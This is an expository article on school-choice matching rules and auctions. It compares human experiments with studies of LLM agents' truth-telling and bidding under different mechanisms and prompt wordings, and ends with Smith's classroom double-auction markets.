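Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, works in rounds. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school drops the student it was holding if someone with higher priority applies. In the example, student 1 applies to B, while students 2 and 3 apply to A, which keeps 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which keeps her and drops student 1. Student 1 applies to A, which keeps her and drops student 3. Student 3 applies to B, is rejected, and ends up at C.

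The result (1-A, 2-B, 3-C) is stable but not efficient, because students 1 and 2 each hold the other's first choice. Such losses can be large. Cerrone and colleagues cite an analysis finding that about 4,300 pupils in New York's 2006–07 high-school match could have moved to a school they preferred without hurting anyone else.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, removes this waste. In the example, student 3 caused the waste by applying to A, which displaced student 2 and set off a chain of rejections, yet she lost A anyway. Kesten calls such a student an interrupter. EADA deletes that school from the interrupter's list and runs deferred acceptance again. Student 2 then keeps A, student 1 keeps B, and student 3 ends up at C as before. But student 3 and school A now form a blocking pair, because she has higher priority at A than student 2. Kesten's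 original version waives a student's priority only if she consents, while another version waives it without consent.

Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Every student points to her favourite school, and every school points to the student with the highest priority there. Here, student 1 points to B, B points to student 2, student 2 points to A, and A points to student 1. This forms a cycle, and each student in it gets the school she points to. Student 3 gets what is left. The matching is the same as under EADA, so it has the same blocking pair.

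The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, resembles deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Student 1 gets B immediately, and A takes student 3. B is full by the time student 2 applies, so she ends up at C. If she had ranked B first, she would have got the place instead of student 1.

| Rule | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Blocking pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
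| Deferred acceptance | A (2nd choice) | B (2nd) | C (3rd) | None |
| EADA and top trading cycles | B (1st) | A (1st) | C (3rd) | Student 3 and A |
| Boston, all truthful | B (1st) | C (3rd) | A (1st) | Student 2 and B |
| Boston, student 2 ranks B first | C (3rd) | B (2nd) | A (1st) | Student 1 and A |

The fifth rule, random serial dictatorship, puts the students in a random order and lets each in turn take their favorite of the schools still available. It ignores priorities, so its matchings are often unstable.

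Deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and random serial dictatorship are strategy-proof for the students. Under deferred acceptance, for example, student 2 risks nothing by applying to A first, because B will still admit her over student 1 in a later round. EADA is not strategy-proof, but nobody can gain by misreporting in this example, because students 1 and 2 already get their first choices and student 3 gets C whatever she submits.

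Boston and EADA produce matchings that are efficient for the rankings students submit, so they are reliably efficient only if those rankings are true. Suppose student 2 ranks B first under Boston, and student 1 expects this and ranks A first. The result is 1-A, 2-B, 3-C. This is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only her own report, but students 1 and 2 would both like to swap. The loss can be much greater in a large market. *Asymptotic Equilibrium Analysis of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) describes a market with 1,000 students in which the average student gets about her 7th choice if everyone is truthful and about her 145th in one equilibrium.

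### How truthfully people report

The usual measure is the truth-telling rate, the share of participants who submit exactly the ranking the experimenter assigned them. It is strict, because a participant who swaps only her last two choices counts as untruthful even if the swap could never affect the outcome.

People often misreport even when the rule is strategy-proof. Chen and Sönmez (2006), who ran the first school-choice experiment, found a high rate of misreporting under the Boston mechanism, which made its matchings less efficient. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, report that the truth-telling rate under deferred acceptance in that experiment was 55 to 72 percent, depending on the preferences assigned. In later experiments by other researchers, the rate has ranged from 16 percent to above 90 percent.

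Cerrone and colleagues compared deferred acceptance with EADA. Participants played in groups of five for 20 rounds, keeping the same role throughout. A first choice earned 25 points and a last choice earned 3, with four points worth one euro. Participants could see everyone's preferences and all the priorities, but received no advice about telling the truth. The experiment used three markets, which differed in whether anyone could profit from lying under EADA. In all three, people were more truthful under EADA than under deferred acceptance, the reverse of what strategy-proofness would suggest. Cerrone and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that EADA may be so hard to manipulate that people give up and tell the truth. The second is that participants who gained the most from its adjustments were also the most truthful.

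Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents, the people who fill in school applications, and 216 students for comparison. Each participant submitted one ranking of seven schools, and parents earned £55 if they got their first choice. Only 26 percent of parents ranked the schools truthfully under deferred acceptance, compared with 29 percent under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), and the difference could easily be chance. Confusion about the procedure probably doesn't explain the low rates, since 88 percent of participants passed the comprehension quizzes.

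These misreports did more harm under EADA than under deferred acceptance. Under deferred acceptance, participants' matches had an average rank of 2.84 in their true preferences, compared with 2.72 if everyone had reported truthfully. Under EADA, the average was 2.74 instead of 2.44. The misreports therefore reduced EADA's advantage from 0.28 of a rank to 0.10, as one would expect from a rule whose efficiency depends on honest reports.

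### Twenty-one thousand matchings with LLM agents

Hoshino and colleagues ran the main study of LLM agents in these mechanisms, published in June 2026. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Each market has five agents who apply and five who accept, and each agent can have only one partner. The prompt gives an agent its own ranking and everyone else's. Hoshino and colleagues chose complete information as the hardest test because it makes profitable lies easiest to find.

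In five of the markets, applicants submit rankings and a program applies one of the five rules. In the other two, applicants and acceptors negotiate in free text. Three cover stories present the agents as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. There are five preference profiles, three taken from Cerrone and colleagues. The models are GPT-5.2 (the December 2025 version, with reasoning turned off) and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study has 100 trials for each of the 210 combinations of market, cover story, preference profile and model, for a total of 21,000 matchings.

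There are far fewer different situations than trials. Under each mechanism, an agent answers one prompt without seeing what the others do, so 100 trials sample its answer to the same prompt 100 times. Each model faced 75 prompts per mechanism (five profiles, five roles and three stories). The trials measure precisely how often a model answers these prompts truthfully, but they provide little information about how truthful it would be with other preferences.

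### Rules against free negotiation

In the "passive" negotiation market, a program randomly pairs applicants with acceptors each round, while in the "active" market applicants choose whom to write to. Each side sends one message per round, an applicant can formally apply at any time, and an acceptance is final. Negotiation ends when everyone has a partner or after 30 rounds.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Passive negotiation did so in at most 60 percent of trials, and active negotiation in less than 70 percent in most settings. Efficiency was at least 99 percent in every setting under random serial dictatorship and at most 46 percent under passive negotiation.

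Active negotiation matched deferred acceptance in three settings, with stability of 99 or 100 percent. Two were Gemini's job markets with the first and second preference profiles, and the third was GPT-5.2's high-school market with the second. These settings were easy because the applicants' preferences conflicted little. In the first profile, every applicant has a different first choice, so they don't compete. In the second, three applicants want the same partner, but the two who lose can both have their second choice without displacing anyone. GPT-5.2's active negotiations were also unusually efficient with this second profile, at 84 to 93 percent depending on the story.

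In passive negotiation, an applicant meets any given partner in a fifth of the rounds. If both stay in the market, they have a 99.9 percent chance of meeting at least once in 30 rounds, so the agents had time to wait, and the random pairing can't explain the poor results. But the prompts told them to "consider compromising" when the other party was low on their list, and since acceptances were final, an early compromise could not be undone. A company might have done much better if it could have held one applicant provisionally while talking to others, as in deferred acceptance. The study therefore shows that deferred acceptance beats this form of negotiation under these instructions. The size of the gap could change if the form of negotiation or the instructions were different.

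The efficiency score is also somewhat unfair to the negotiators. It counts only the applicants' preferences, but the companies are also agents, instructed to get the best applicant they can, so a company that bargains well may lower the score. In the third and fifth profiles, no stable matching is efficient for the applicants, so any stable matching the agents negotiate counts as a failure.

*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulates a Chinese marriage market in which LLM agents meet only some of the candidates and learn from experience who is likely to accept them. The outcomes compared favourably with classical and decentralised baselines on welfare and stability. This suggests that decentralised matching between LLM agents can work, but the agents' preferences come from the language model rather than an experimenter, so the study does not test whether agents pursue a goal assigned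 to them.

### Truth-telling compared with people

Hoshino and colleagues compare their agents with people in the two markets where someone can profit from lying under EADA. The table shows these rates, in percent, alongside those from other markets.

| Participants and market | Deferred acceptance | EADA |
|---|---|---|
| People, no profitable lies (Cerrone and colleagues) | 44 | 67 |
| People, first manipulable market (Cerrone and colleagues) | 55 | 70 |
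| People, second manipulable market (Cerrone and colleagues) | 55 | 64 |
| Parents, seven schools (Freer and colleagues) | 26 | 29 |
| LLM agents, both manipulable markets (Hoshino and colleagues) | 95 | 87 |

The agents were more truthful than people under both rules. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted this for deferred acceptance but expected the opposite for EADA, because they thought rational agents would exploit its weakness. The agents were also more truthful under deferred acceptance than under EADA, whereas people were more truthful under EADA, except for the parents, who were equally truthful under both. A school authority that used these agents to predict under which rule families would be more truthful would therefore choose the wrong rule, or see a difference where there is none.

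The human and LLM figures are not fully comparable. The agents answered once, while the people played 20 rounds. People's truthfulness started high and dropped within the first few rounds, perhaps because they were curious to try something else, so comparing the agents with people's first-round answers would probably show a smaller gap. The EADA comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the people in these two markets could refuse to waive their priority and the agents could not. In the market where Cerrone and colleagues tried both versions, enforcing the waiver lowered human truth-telling from 71 to 62 percent. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 40 points under deferred acceptance, though some human experiments have found rates similar to the agents'.

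The example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print for deferred acceptance includes the removal of interrupters, which belongs to EADA. This is probably a slip in the appendix, because agents' truth-telling differed significantly between the two rules in nearly every condition, which would not have happened if they had received the same text under both. Still, readers cannot check the exact wording that produced the 95 percent figure.

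### Lying when it pays

Agents reported truthfully far less often under the Boston mechanism than under any other rule, and their misreports often worked. For example, if everyone is truthful in the third preference profile, agent E loses its first choice to a rival with higher priority, finds the next three already taken and ends up with its last. If E instead ranks its fourth choice first, it beats the only other applicant there. E misreported frequently in the experiment and usually ended up with the same partner or a better one.

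A principal would want this behaviour from a delegate, but people seem to find it harder than the LLM agents did. In experiments by Featherstone and Niederle (2016), as summarised by Hoshino and colleagues, many participants misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, but not in the way that would be best in theory. The results are only loosely comparable because those participants lacked the complete information that the LLM agents had.

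The evidence that agents gained by misreporting is also weaker than it looks. Hoshino and colleagues compare each agent's result with what it would have got if all five had been truthful. An agent that misreports and does better may have benefited from another agent's misreport instead. A cleaner test would replace only that agent's report with its true ranking, leave the other four unchanged, and run the mechanism again. The researchers have the data to do this. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it was not part of their registered plan.

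Under EADA, misreporting seldom helped and often hurt, even in the markets where an agent could have gained by lying. The agents may have misunderstood the rule or reasoned too cleverly about their rivals, but the results don't show which. Freer and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful under every rule, and under EADA they tended to get worse schools.

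Agents misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, and efficiency suffered. One of Hoshino and colleagues' hypotheses is that theoretically efficient mechanisms produce more efficient matchings than the others, but they classify Boston in two ways. Their overview of the theory marks it as efficient, assuming everyone is truthful, which makes its low score a counterexample. Their results section lists it with deferred acceptance among the mechanisms that do not satisfy efficiency, in which case the low score supports the hypothesis.

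### Top trading cycles and the job market

Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance are both strategy-proof, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 were less truthful under top trading cycles. Gemini's truth-telling rate under that rule was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under EADA, where lying can benefit an agent. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA. Under random serial dictatorship, the simplest rule, truth-telling rates were 99 to 100 percent, compared with 40 and 60 percent in two human experiments.

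Even occasional misreporting matters, because one false report can make the matching worse for everyone. If each of five agents is truthful 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five are truthful in 77 percent of markets. If each is truthful 80 percent of the time, all five are truthful in only 33 percent. This helps explain why top trading cycles, which is always efficient when reports are truthful, produced efficient matchings in fewer than half the trials in some job markets. EADA and top trading cycles did worse than deferred acceptance in the second and fourth profiles, where all three rules would have produced an efficient matching from truthful reports. They did better in the third and fifth profiles, where deferred acceptance is inefficient even when every agent is truthful.

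It is unclear whether people share the agents' difficulty with trading loops. Hoshino and colleagues argue that people are usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, and cite one experiment in which 87 to 96 percent were truthful under top trading cycles. They also cite 56 to 72 percent from Chen and Sönmez, but Freer and colleagues attribute almost the same range to deferred acceptance in that experiment. Chen and Sönmez also found, contrary to theory, that deferred acceptance produced more efficient matchings than top trading cycles, so people may have the same difficulty.

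The cover story changed the agents' behavior even though the rules and preferences stayed the same. Agents were less truthful as job seekers than as students or parents, by about 4 percentage points on average, and their matchings were less efficient by about 7 points. The drop was most visible with GPT-5.2, whose matchings under deferred acceptance were less stable in the job market (mostly 85 to 95 percent) than in the other two stories. A script that always reported preferences truthfully would have reached 100 percent stability in all three.

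### Understanding, recall or copying

An agent may report truthfully because it worked out from the rules that misreporting can't help it, or because it recognised deferred acceptance and repeated the textbook advice to be honest. Recall clearly plays some part, since the agents named the mechanisms and mentioned dominant strategies in their written reasoning even though Hoshino and colleagues had left both out of the prompts. The prompts for deferred acceptance and EADA also borrow their instructions from Cerrone and colleagues, whose paper was public long before either model came out.

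The cover stories fit this reading too. Most writing on these mechanisms is about schools, while advice on finding a job is full of tactics, so an agent that relies on what it has read might well be less honest as a job seeker. This is an untested guess, and one reason to doubt it is that deferred acceptance is also well known for matching young doctors to jobs.

But recall doesn't explain all of the results. Honesty is equally standard advice under top trading cycles, yet agents followed it less, possibly because they didn't recognise the procedure from its description. The Boston mechanism provides better evidence of reasoning. A model can easily recall a general warning against ranking popular schools first, but it has to use the preferences in the prompt to find the one school where agent E can beat its rivals. The failures under EADA suggest that models lose this ability as the rules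 become more complicated.

An even simpler explanation is that the agent copies the list it is given. The prompt supplies a "True Preference List" and asks for a ranking, so the agent can return the same list without any reasoning. *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, the registered plan for an experiment on people, raises the same concern about human truth-telling, which may be a default rather than a strategy. The experiment therefore includes a "reverse" version of deferred acceptance, in which telling the truth is not the best choice. The Boston mechanism partly serves this purpose for LLM agents, and their frequent misreports there show that they do not always copy. A reverse version would be a stricter test because it would resemble standard deferred acceptance, but an agent that gave the textbook answer and reported truthfully would do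 worse.

The distinction matters to anyone who delegates a school application to an agent, because the actual rule may differ from the textbook one. Some systems limit how many schools a family may list, and deferred acceptance is then no longer strategy-proof. If each student in the example could list only two schools, student 3 would truthfully list A and B, be rejected by both and have no school. By listing A and C, she would get C. An agent would have to understand the rule, rather than just remember "be honest", to see this.

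Researchers can also test understanding directly by asking a model to work out the matching. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can reason about rankings and carry out matching algorithms, and *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) provides a benchmark for markets in which participants on one side can have several partners. Neither paper has the model take part in the market. Testing the same models both as participants and on working out the matching would show whether those that report truthfully are also the ones that can calculate what they would have got by lying.

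High truthfulness may also be specific to the models and prompts that Hoshino and colleagues used. In the matching experiments of *Engineering Simplicity*, agents played much better when told why honesty is safe under deferred acceptance, so they had not worked this out or remembered it on their own.

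## Changing how the same mechanism is presented

A second-price auction and an ascending clock auction give the item to the same bidder at the same price if all bidders play well. Researchers use such pairs to measure the effect of presentation, keeping the allocation rule and incentives fixed while varying only the sequence of choices or the explanation. In a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent should bid its value or submit its true ranking even if new wording changes how its rivals behave. If the agent moves closer to or further from that benchmark by more than chance would explain, the change comes from the presentation.

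### Obvious strategy-proofness

People play clock auctions better than sealed-bid auctions, although both are strategy-proof. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter property that separates them. Honesty is obviously dominant for a participant if, at every point where she could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant.

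*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) illustrates the difference with a bidder who values an item at $40. If the clock shows $30 and she stays, planning to leave at $40, she either wins at a price between $30 and $40 or loses and pays nothing. Her worst result is a gain of zero, the same as if she left now. If the clock shows $41, leaving gives her zero, and staying can only win her the item for more than it is worth to her. At every price she can decide without thinking about her rivals.

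Now suppose she submits a sealed bid, choosing between $40 and $50. At worst, bidding $40 means she loses and earns zero. At best, bidding $50 means she wins at a low price, say $10, and earns $30. The sealed bid therefore fails the test, even though $50 never does better than $40. To see that $50 never does better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, which economists call contingent reasoning. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person incapable of contingent reasoning could recognise it as dominant.

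Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the first five rounds, the closing price differed from the theoretical price by an average of $8.04 in sealed-bid auctions and $3.19 in clock auctions. The students also divided four cash prizes by serial dictatorship. When they submitted rankings in advance, 36 percent of games ended differently from the theoretical prediction, compared with 7 percent when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

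Many mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li showed this for top trading cycles with three or more participants. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) showed it for stable matching, except where the schools' priorities are sufficiently aligned. But agents can play well without the property. Hoshino and colleagues found that LLM agents were almost always truthful under serial dictatorship even when they submitted their rankings in advance, which makes the mechanism no longer obviously strategy-proof.

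### Four models and a rising price

Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes applied these ideas to LLM agents in *Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which can follow the tasks but make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. Each auction had three bidders with private values between $0 and $49. The clock price rose by 50 cents at a time, and agents did not learn when a rival left. The table gives the average bid minus value, in dollars.

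| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models underbid less in the clock auction, though Gemini improved only slightly. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value, and errors that large mostly disappeared with the clock.

The clock both removes the need for contingent reasoning and turns an open question into a choice between staying and leaving. In human experiments, researchers have attributed its benefit more to the feedback it gives than to the step-by-step choices. That explanation fits these agents poorly because they had no results from earlier auctions to learn from. Merely describing the sealed bid as a clock was unreliable. As in the tests by Shah and colleagues, it helped some models and hurt Gemini, and Zhu and colleagues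 found no statistically significant effect overall.

### Giving agents a fact or asking them to think

An auctioneer cannot always replace sealed bids with a clock, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the prompt. One addition, the "payoff tree", described two paths: the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and any other bidder loses and pays nothing. It also explained that a bid determines which path the bidder is on, not what the bidder pays. A shorter "safety" text included only that last point.

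They tested similar additions in a school-choice market with four students, four single-seat schools and deferred acceptance. The payoff tree for this market listed what happens after each acceptance or rejection. The safety text included the phrase "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", meaning that a student turned down by one school loses nothing at the next. The score is the share of school pairs that a student ranks in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent schools gives an error of 17 percent.

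The table shows averages over the four models. Zhu and colleagues tested the planning prompts only in matching, because a sealed-bid auction has no later rounds to plan for.

| Added text | Bid minus value | Pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Safety text | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Plan one rejection ahead | – | 7.8% |
| Plan two rejections ahead | – | 5.1% |
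| What will the others do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| What do the others think you will do? | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| "You are risk-averse" | −$4.71 | 18.8% |

Agents put about one pair in the wrong order in every four rankings with the standard prompt, and about one pair in every 80 rankings with the rejection text. In the auctions, the payoff tree produced about 70 percent as much improvement as the clock. Claude's average bid hardly changed, but only because its overbids and underbids had been cancelling out. The average gap between its bids and its values, in either direction, fell from $2.02 to $1.11.

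The payoff tree may help because it lays out the cases or because it states the crucial fact about payment. Results from two other prompts suggest that stating the fact is what helps. One prompt asked bidders to list their rivals' possible bids and find the best response to each, and the other asked them to consider the worst case for every bid. Both called for contingent reasoning without supplying the answer, and neither had a detectable effect on bids overall.

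The prompts to plan ahead did most harm to Gemma, whose ranking error rose from 2.6 to 12.7 percent with one-step planning, and to GPT-4o, whose error rose from 1.0 to 4.8 percent. Claude and Gemini barely changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents who don't realise that honesty is safe use the extra reasoning to second-guess their true preferences. The wording of the prompts could also explain the increase. The one-step prompt asks the agent which school it would try after a rejection and then, "Does this affect how you should rank schools?" An agent could easily take that as a hint that it should. The prompt about rivals ends in a similar way. A control prompt with the same closing question but no planning exercise would show how much the question alone raises the error.

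One prompt about rivals had the opposite effect, reducing the average distance from value from $3.16 to $2.13. It included a statement that all bidders were rational and knew this of each other, and a question about whether there was a strategy they would all converge on. This also looks like a response to a hint, since the question implies that such a strategy exists.

The paper's appendix groups the successful rejection text under forward planning, together with two similar statements (one is "your options never shrink") and a prompt to simulate the whole algorithm. The paper gives no results for these other three. The finding that planning hurts is therefore based on two prompts, and readers can't tell whether the rejection text was typical of its group or the best of it.

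An explanation also requires the bidder's trust, which a clock auction doesn't. Li recalls that Google once told advertisers, wrongly, that bidding their true value was the best strategy in its auctions. An agent that bids well because its prompt says honest bidding is safe might also follow a false assurance. Zhu and colleagues ran a pilot with false safety statements but have not released the results.

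### Scoring a sequence of yes-or-no answers

Zhu and colleagues also built a counterpart to the clock auction for matching, using priorities for which an obviously strategy-proof version exists. Schools W and Y give student A top priority, schools X and Z give it to student B, and every school ranks students C and D below both. A program asks a student with top priority at some school whether that school is her favourite among those left, rather than collecting rankings. If she says yes, she gets that school immediately.

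Suppose A likes X best and Y second. She is asked about W and then Y, and truthfully says no to both. If B then takes X, A has top priority at all the remaining schools and can choose Y. If B doesn't take X, A can have X. Saying no to Y gets her X or Y, while saying yes gets her Y, so her worst result from answering honestly is as good as her best result from lying.

When the researchers reconstructed rankings from the answers, all four models had an error of zero, but this score could not detect most mistakes. A student who gets a school after one choice has revealed no order between two schools, and the scoring program recorded such cases as zero error. If an agent rejects its favourite school, the reconstructed ranking may not show that either.

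Zhu and colleagues therefore checked each answer against the student's true preferences, excluding decisions where only one school remained. Claude was wrong in 16 of 194 decisions (8.2 percent) and Gemma in 3 of 210 (1.4 percent). Gemini made no errors in 179 decisions and GPT-4o made none in 188.

In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude refused its favourite school. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included the statement that a refused school "remains available", when in fact another student might take it first. An agent that believed this could think that refusing carried no risk.

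These error rates cannot show whether the sequential version helped, because Claude's 8.2 percent is a share of decisions and its 5.8 percent under the standard version is a share of school pairs. A fairer comparison would use the outcome, such as the share of markets in which every student gets the school she would have gotten with honest answers. Li's measure for serial dictatorships works this way and applies to both rankings and sequential choices. Zhu and colleagues could calculate it because they recorded the final matches.

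### What agents wrote and what they bid

Each agent wrote a short plan before it bid. Zhu and colleagues searched about 22,000 of these plans for 18 kinds of statement, such as a correct description of the payment rule or speculation about rivals.

The plans help explain why most of these models underbid in second-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o seems to have applied much the same rule of thumb to both first-price and second-price auctions. An intention to bid below value appeared in 66 percent of its first-price plans and 68 percent of its second-price plans, and its bids averaged 82 percent of value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in second-price auctions.

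But changes in the plans poorly predicted which prompts improved the bids. The table shows the share of plans containing the language each prompt was meant to encourage, and the average absolute difference between bid and value. The baselines differ slightly because the prompts belong to different sets of experiments.

| Added text | Language counted | Share of plans | Distance from value |
|---|---|---|---|
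| Safety text | The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| Payoff tree | The second-highest price | 33% → 33% | $3.20 → $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case | Worst cases | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| What will the others do? | Rivals' values or bids | 28% → 43% | $3.16 → $3.93 |
| "You are risk-averse" | Risk | 29% → 99% | $3.20 → $4.71 |

The safety text and the payoff tree improved the bids but not the explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the safety text repeated its point. The worst-case prompt changed the language of the plans but had little effect on the bids. The last two prompts also changed the language, but made the bids worse. Part of the change in language is repetition, since a prompt that mentions rivals will produce plans that mention rivals.

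The agents may have understood more than their plans showed, so it would be too strong to conclude that they bid better without understanding more. The prompt limited plans to 50 words (though many were longer), and an agent that has just read why honest bidding is safe has little reason to repeat it. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases. When Zhu and colleagues had another language model label a sample of plans, its labels agreed only moderately with the keyword labels, but it too found few such explanations.

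When a plan named a dollar amount, the agent almost always bid close to it, so a reader could have predicted the bid from the plan. But the reader could not have judged from the plan's reasons whether the prompt had helped. A company that tests prompts for a bidding agent should therefore score the bids rather than the agent's stated reasons.

### How firm the differences are

About 40 percent of the plans for sealed second-price auctions exactly duplicated another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value, so the number of plans greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. The main results held when Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis without duplicates, which reduced the number of plans from 14,073 to 8,839.

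The researchers also compared 20 prompts with the standard one. If none had any effect, on average one would still pass the 5 percent significance threshold by chance. The safety text and the payoff tree, two of the four prompts that the researchers designated as primary, pass before correction, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.017, but narrowly fail after correction for all 20 comparisons, both at 0.068. The harm from asking about rivals' behaviour and from the risk-averse instruction remains significant after correction, at 0.027.

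None of these four effects is significant in a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation, but four models are too few for that test to be informative. Even if a prompt were equally likely to help or harm each model, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The consistency across models is encouraging, and the payoff tree also reduced ranking errors for all four models in matching. However, showing that the effects hold for language models in general would require testing many more models.

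### Stronger models

The appendix repeats the auction tests with four more capable models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard sealed-bid prompt, their bids were on average 3 cents from value, which left the safety text and the payoff tree almost nothing to improve. The language model that labelled the plans found a reason why honest bidding is safe in 45 percent of these models' plans, compared with 2.7 percent of the older four models' plans.

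A different description of the rules could still mislead them. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) studied descriptions that make it easier to see why honesty is safe. One kind presents the mechanism as a menu, where the other participants' reports determine which options you can have and your own report picks the best of them. In the auction version, the highest rival bid is your "price to win", and you pay that price if your bid exceeds it. An experiment with people had found that such a description had no reliable effect on bids, so Shah and colleagues left it out of their own tests. The description had no detectable effect on the four older models either.

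Claude Sonnet 5, however, went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by an average of $8.70. In 145 plans, it wrongly treated the auction as first-price, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format and bid accordingly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Sonnet 5 was also sensitive to wording in the clock auction, where its average error was $0.49 with one description of how values arise and $2.12 with another. A model that scores almost perfectly under one wording may therefore fail to recognise the same auction under another.

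## Double auctions and the competitive price

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers and can revise them, and each has to judge when a price is good enough to take. There is no single rule an agent can follow to do well whatever the other participants do, as there is in a second-price auction or under deferred acceptance.

### Bids, asks and the spread

The standing bid is the highest offer to buy that nobody has yet accepted, the standing ask is the lowest such offer to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. A bid at or above the standing ask crosses the spread, as does an ask at or below the standing bid. Here is a possible sequence under the rules that Struski and colleagues used.

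| Trader (limit price) | Offer | Result | Standing bid | Standing ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller ($1.25) | Asks $2.60 | First ask | – | $2.60 |
| Buyer ($2.75) | Bids $1.50 | First bid | $1.50 | $2.60 |
| Seller ($1.75) | Asks $2.30 | Improves the ask | $1.50 | $2.30 |
| Buyer ($2.00) | Bids $1.40 | Rejected | $1.50 | $2.30 |
| Buyer ($3.00) | Bids $2.50 | Crosses the spread and trades at $2.30 | | |

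The last buyer bid $2.50 but pays $2.30, because the standing ask sets the price. She earns 70 cents and the seller earns 55. She could have bid $1.51 and waited for a seller to lower the ask, which might have doubled her profit, but another buyer could have taken the $2.30 ask in the meantime. The best length of time to wait depends on how patient the other traders are.

The auction is "continuous" because a trade can happen at any moment. Most centralised financial markets work this way, including the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

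### Six trades and $7.50

At a price of $2.30, four of the eleven buyers would buy and seven of the eleven sellers would sell, so sellers without a buyer have a reason to lower their price. At $1.70, seven buyers would buy and four sellers would sell, so buyers have a reason to outbid each other. The numbers match only at $2.00, where six buyers would buy and six sellers would sell. Total surplus is highest when these six buyers, who value the good most, trade with these six sellers, who have the lowest costs.

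| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Gain | Running total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 33% |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 | 60% |
| $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 | 80% |
| $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 | 93% |
| $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 | 100% |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 | 100% |

The total gain from trade depends on which buyers and sellers trade, not on who trades with whom, because the price only moves money between them.

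A market can lose surplus through missing trades or through the wrong people trading. If the $2.50 buyer and the $1.50 seller both fail to trade, total surplus falls by $1.00 and efficiency is 87 percent. Suppose instead that all twelve traders in the table trade, but two more join them. The $1.75 buyer gets a unit from the $0.75 seller for $1.60, and the $2.25 seller sells to the $3.25 buyer for $2.40. All four make a profit. There are now seven trades instead of six, but total surplus is 50 cents lower because a unit that cost $2.25 has in effect gone to someone who values it at $1.75.

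Even a market with many trades can produce no gains for the traders. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, pointed out that all eleven buyers could trade if each were paired with the seller who had the same limit price, but nobody would gain anything.

### What Smith's students did

Smith ran ten such markets in university classes, mostly with undergraduates. Students raised their hands and called out bids and asks, and anyone on the other side could accept. A trading period lasted five to ten minutes and ended after one or two calls for final offers. Then everyone started again with the same card. Smith didn't pay the students, but he found them highly motivated. Unlike in Chamberlin's design, everyone heard every offer and traders could learn from one period to the next, and Smith thought both changes were important.

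To measure how close prices came to equilibrium, he used a coefficient of convergence:

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

P₀ is the equilibrium price, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the trading prices around P₀ rather than around their own average. If the equilibrium price is $2.00, a market in which every trade happens at $2.40 therefore has a high α, even though its prices never vary. None of the students knew anyone else's limit, but in the market with limits from $0.75 to $3.25, α fell from 11.8 in the first period to 3.5 in the fifth, so the typical distance from $2.00 shrank from about 24 cents to 7 cents.

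Smith did not calculate efficiency, but he recorded how many of the people who traded would not have done so in equilibrium. In the fifth period there were six trades and no such traders, so the students must have realised the entire $7.50. In the fourth there were seven trades, with one buyer and one seller too many, which puts efficiency at 93 percent or less. The other three periods had five trades each, all between people who would also have traded in equilibrium.

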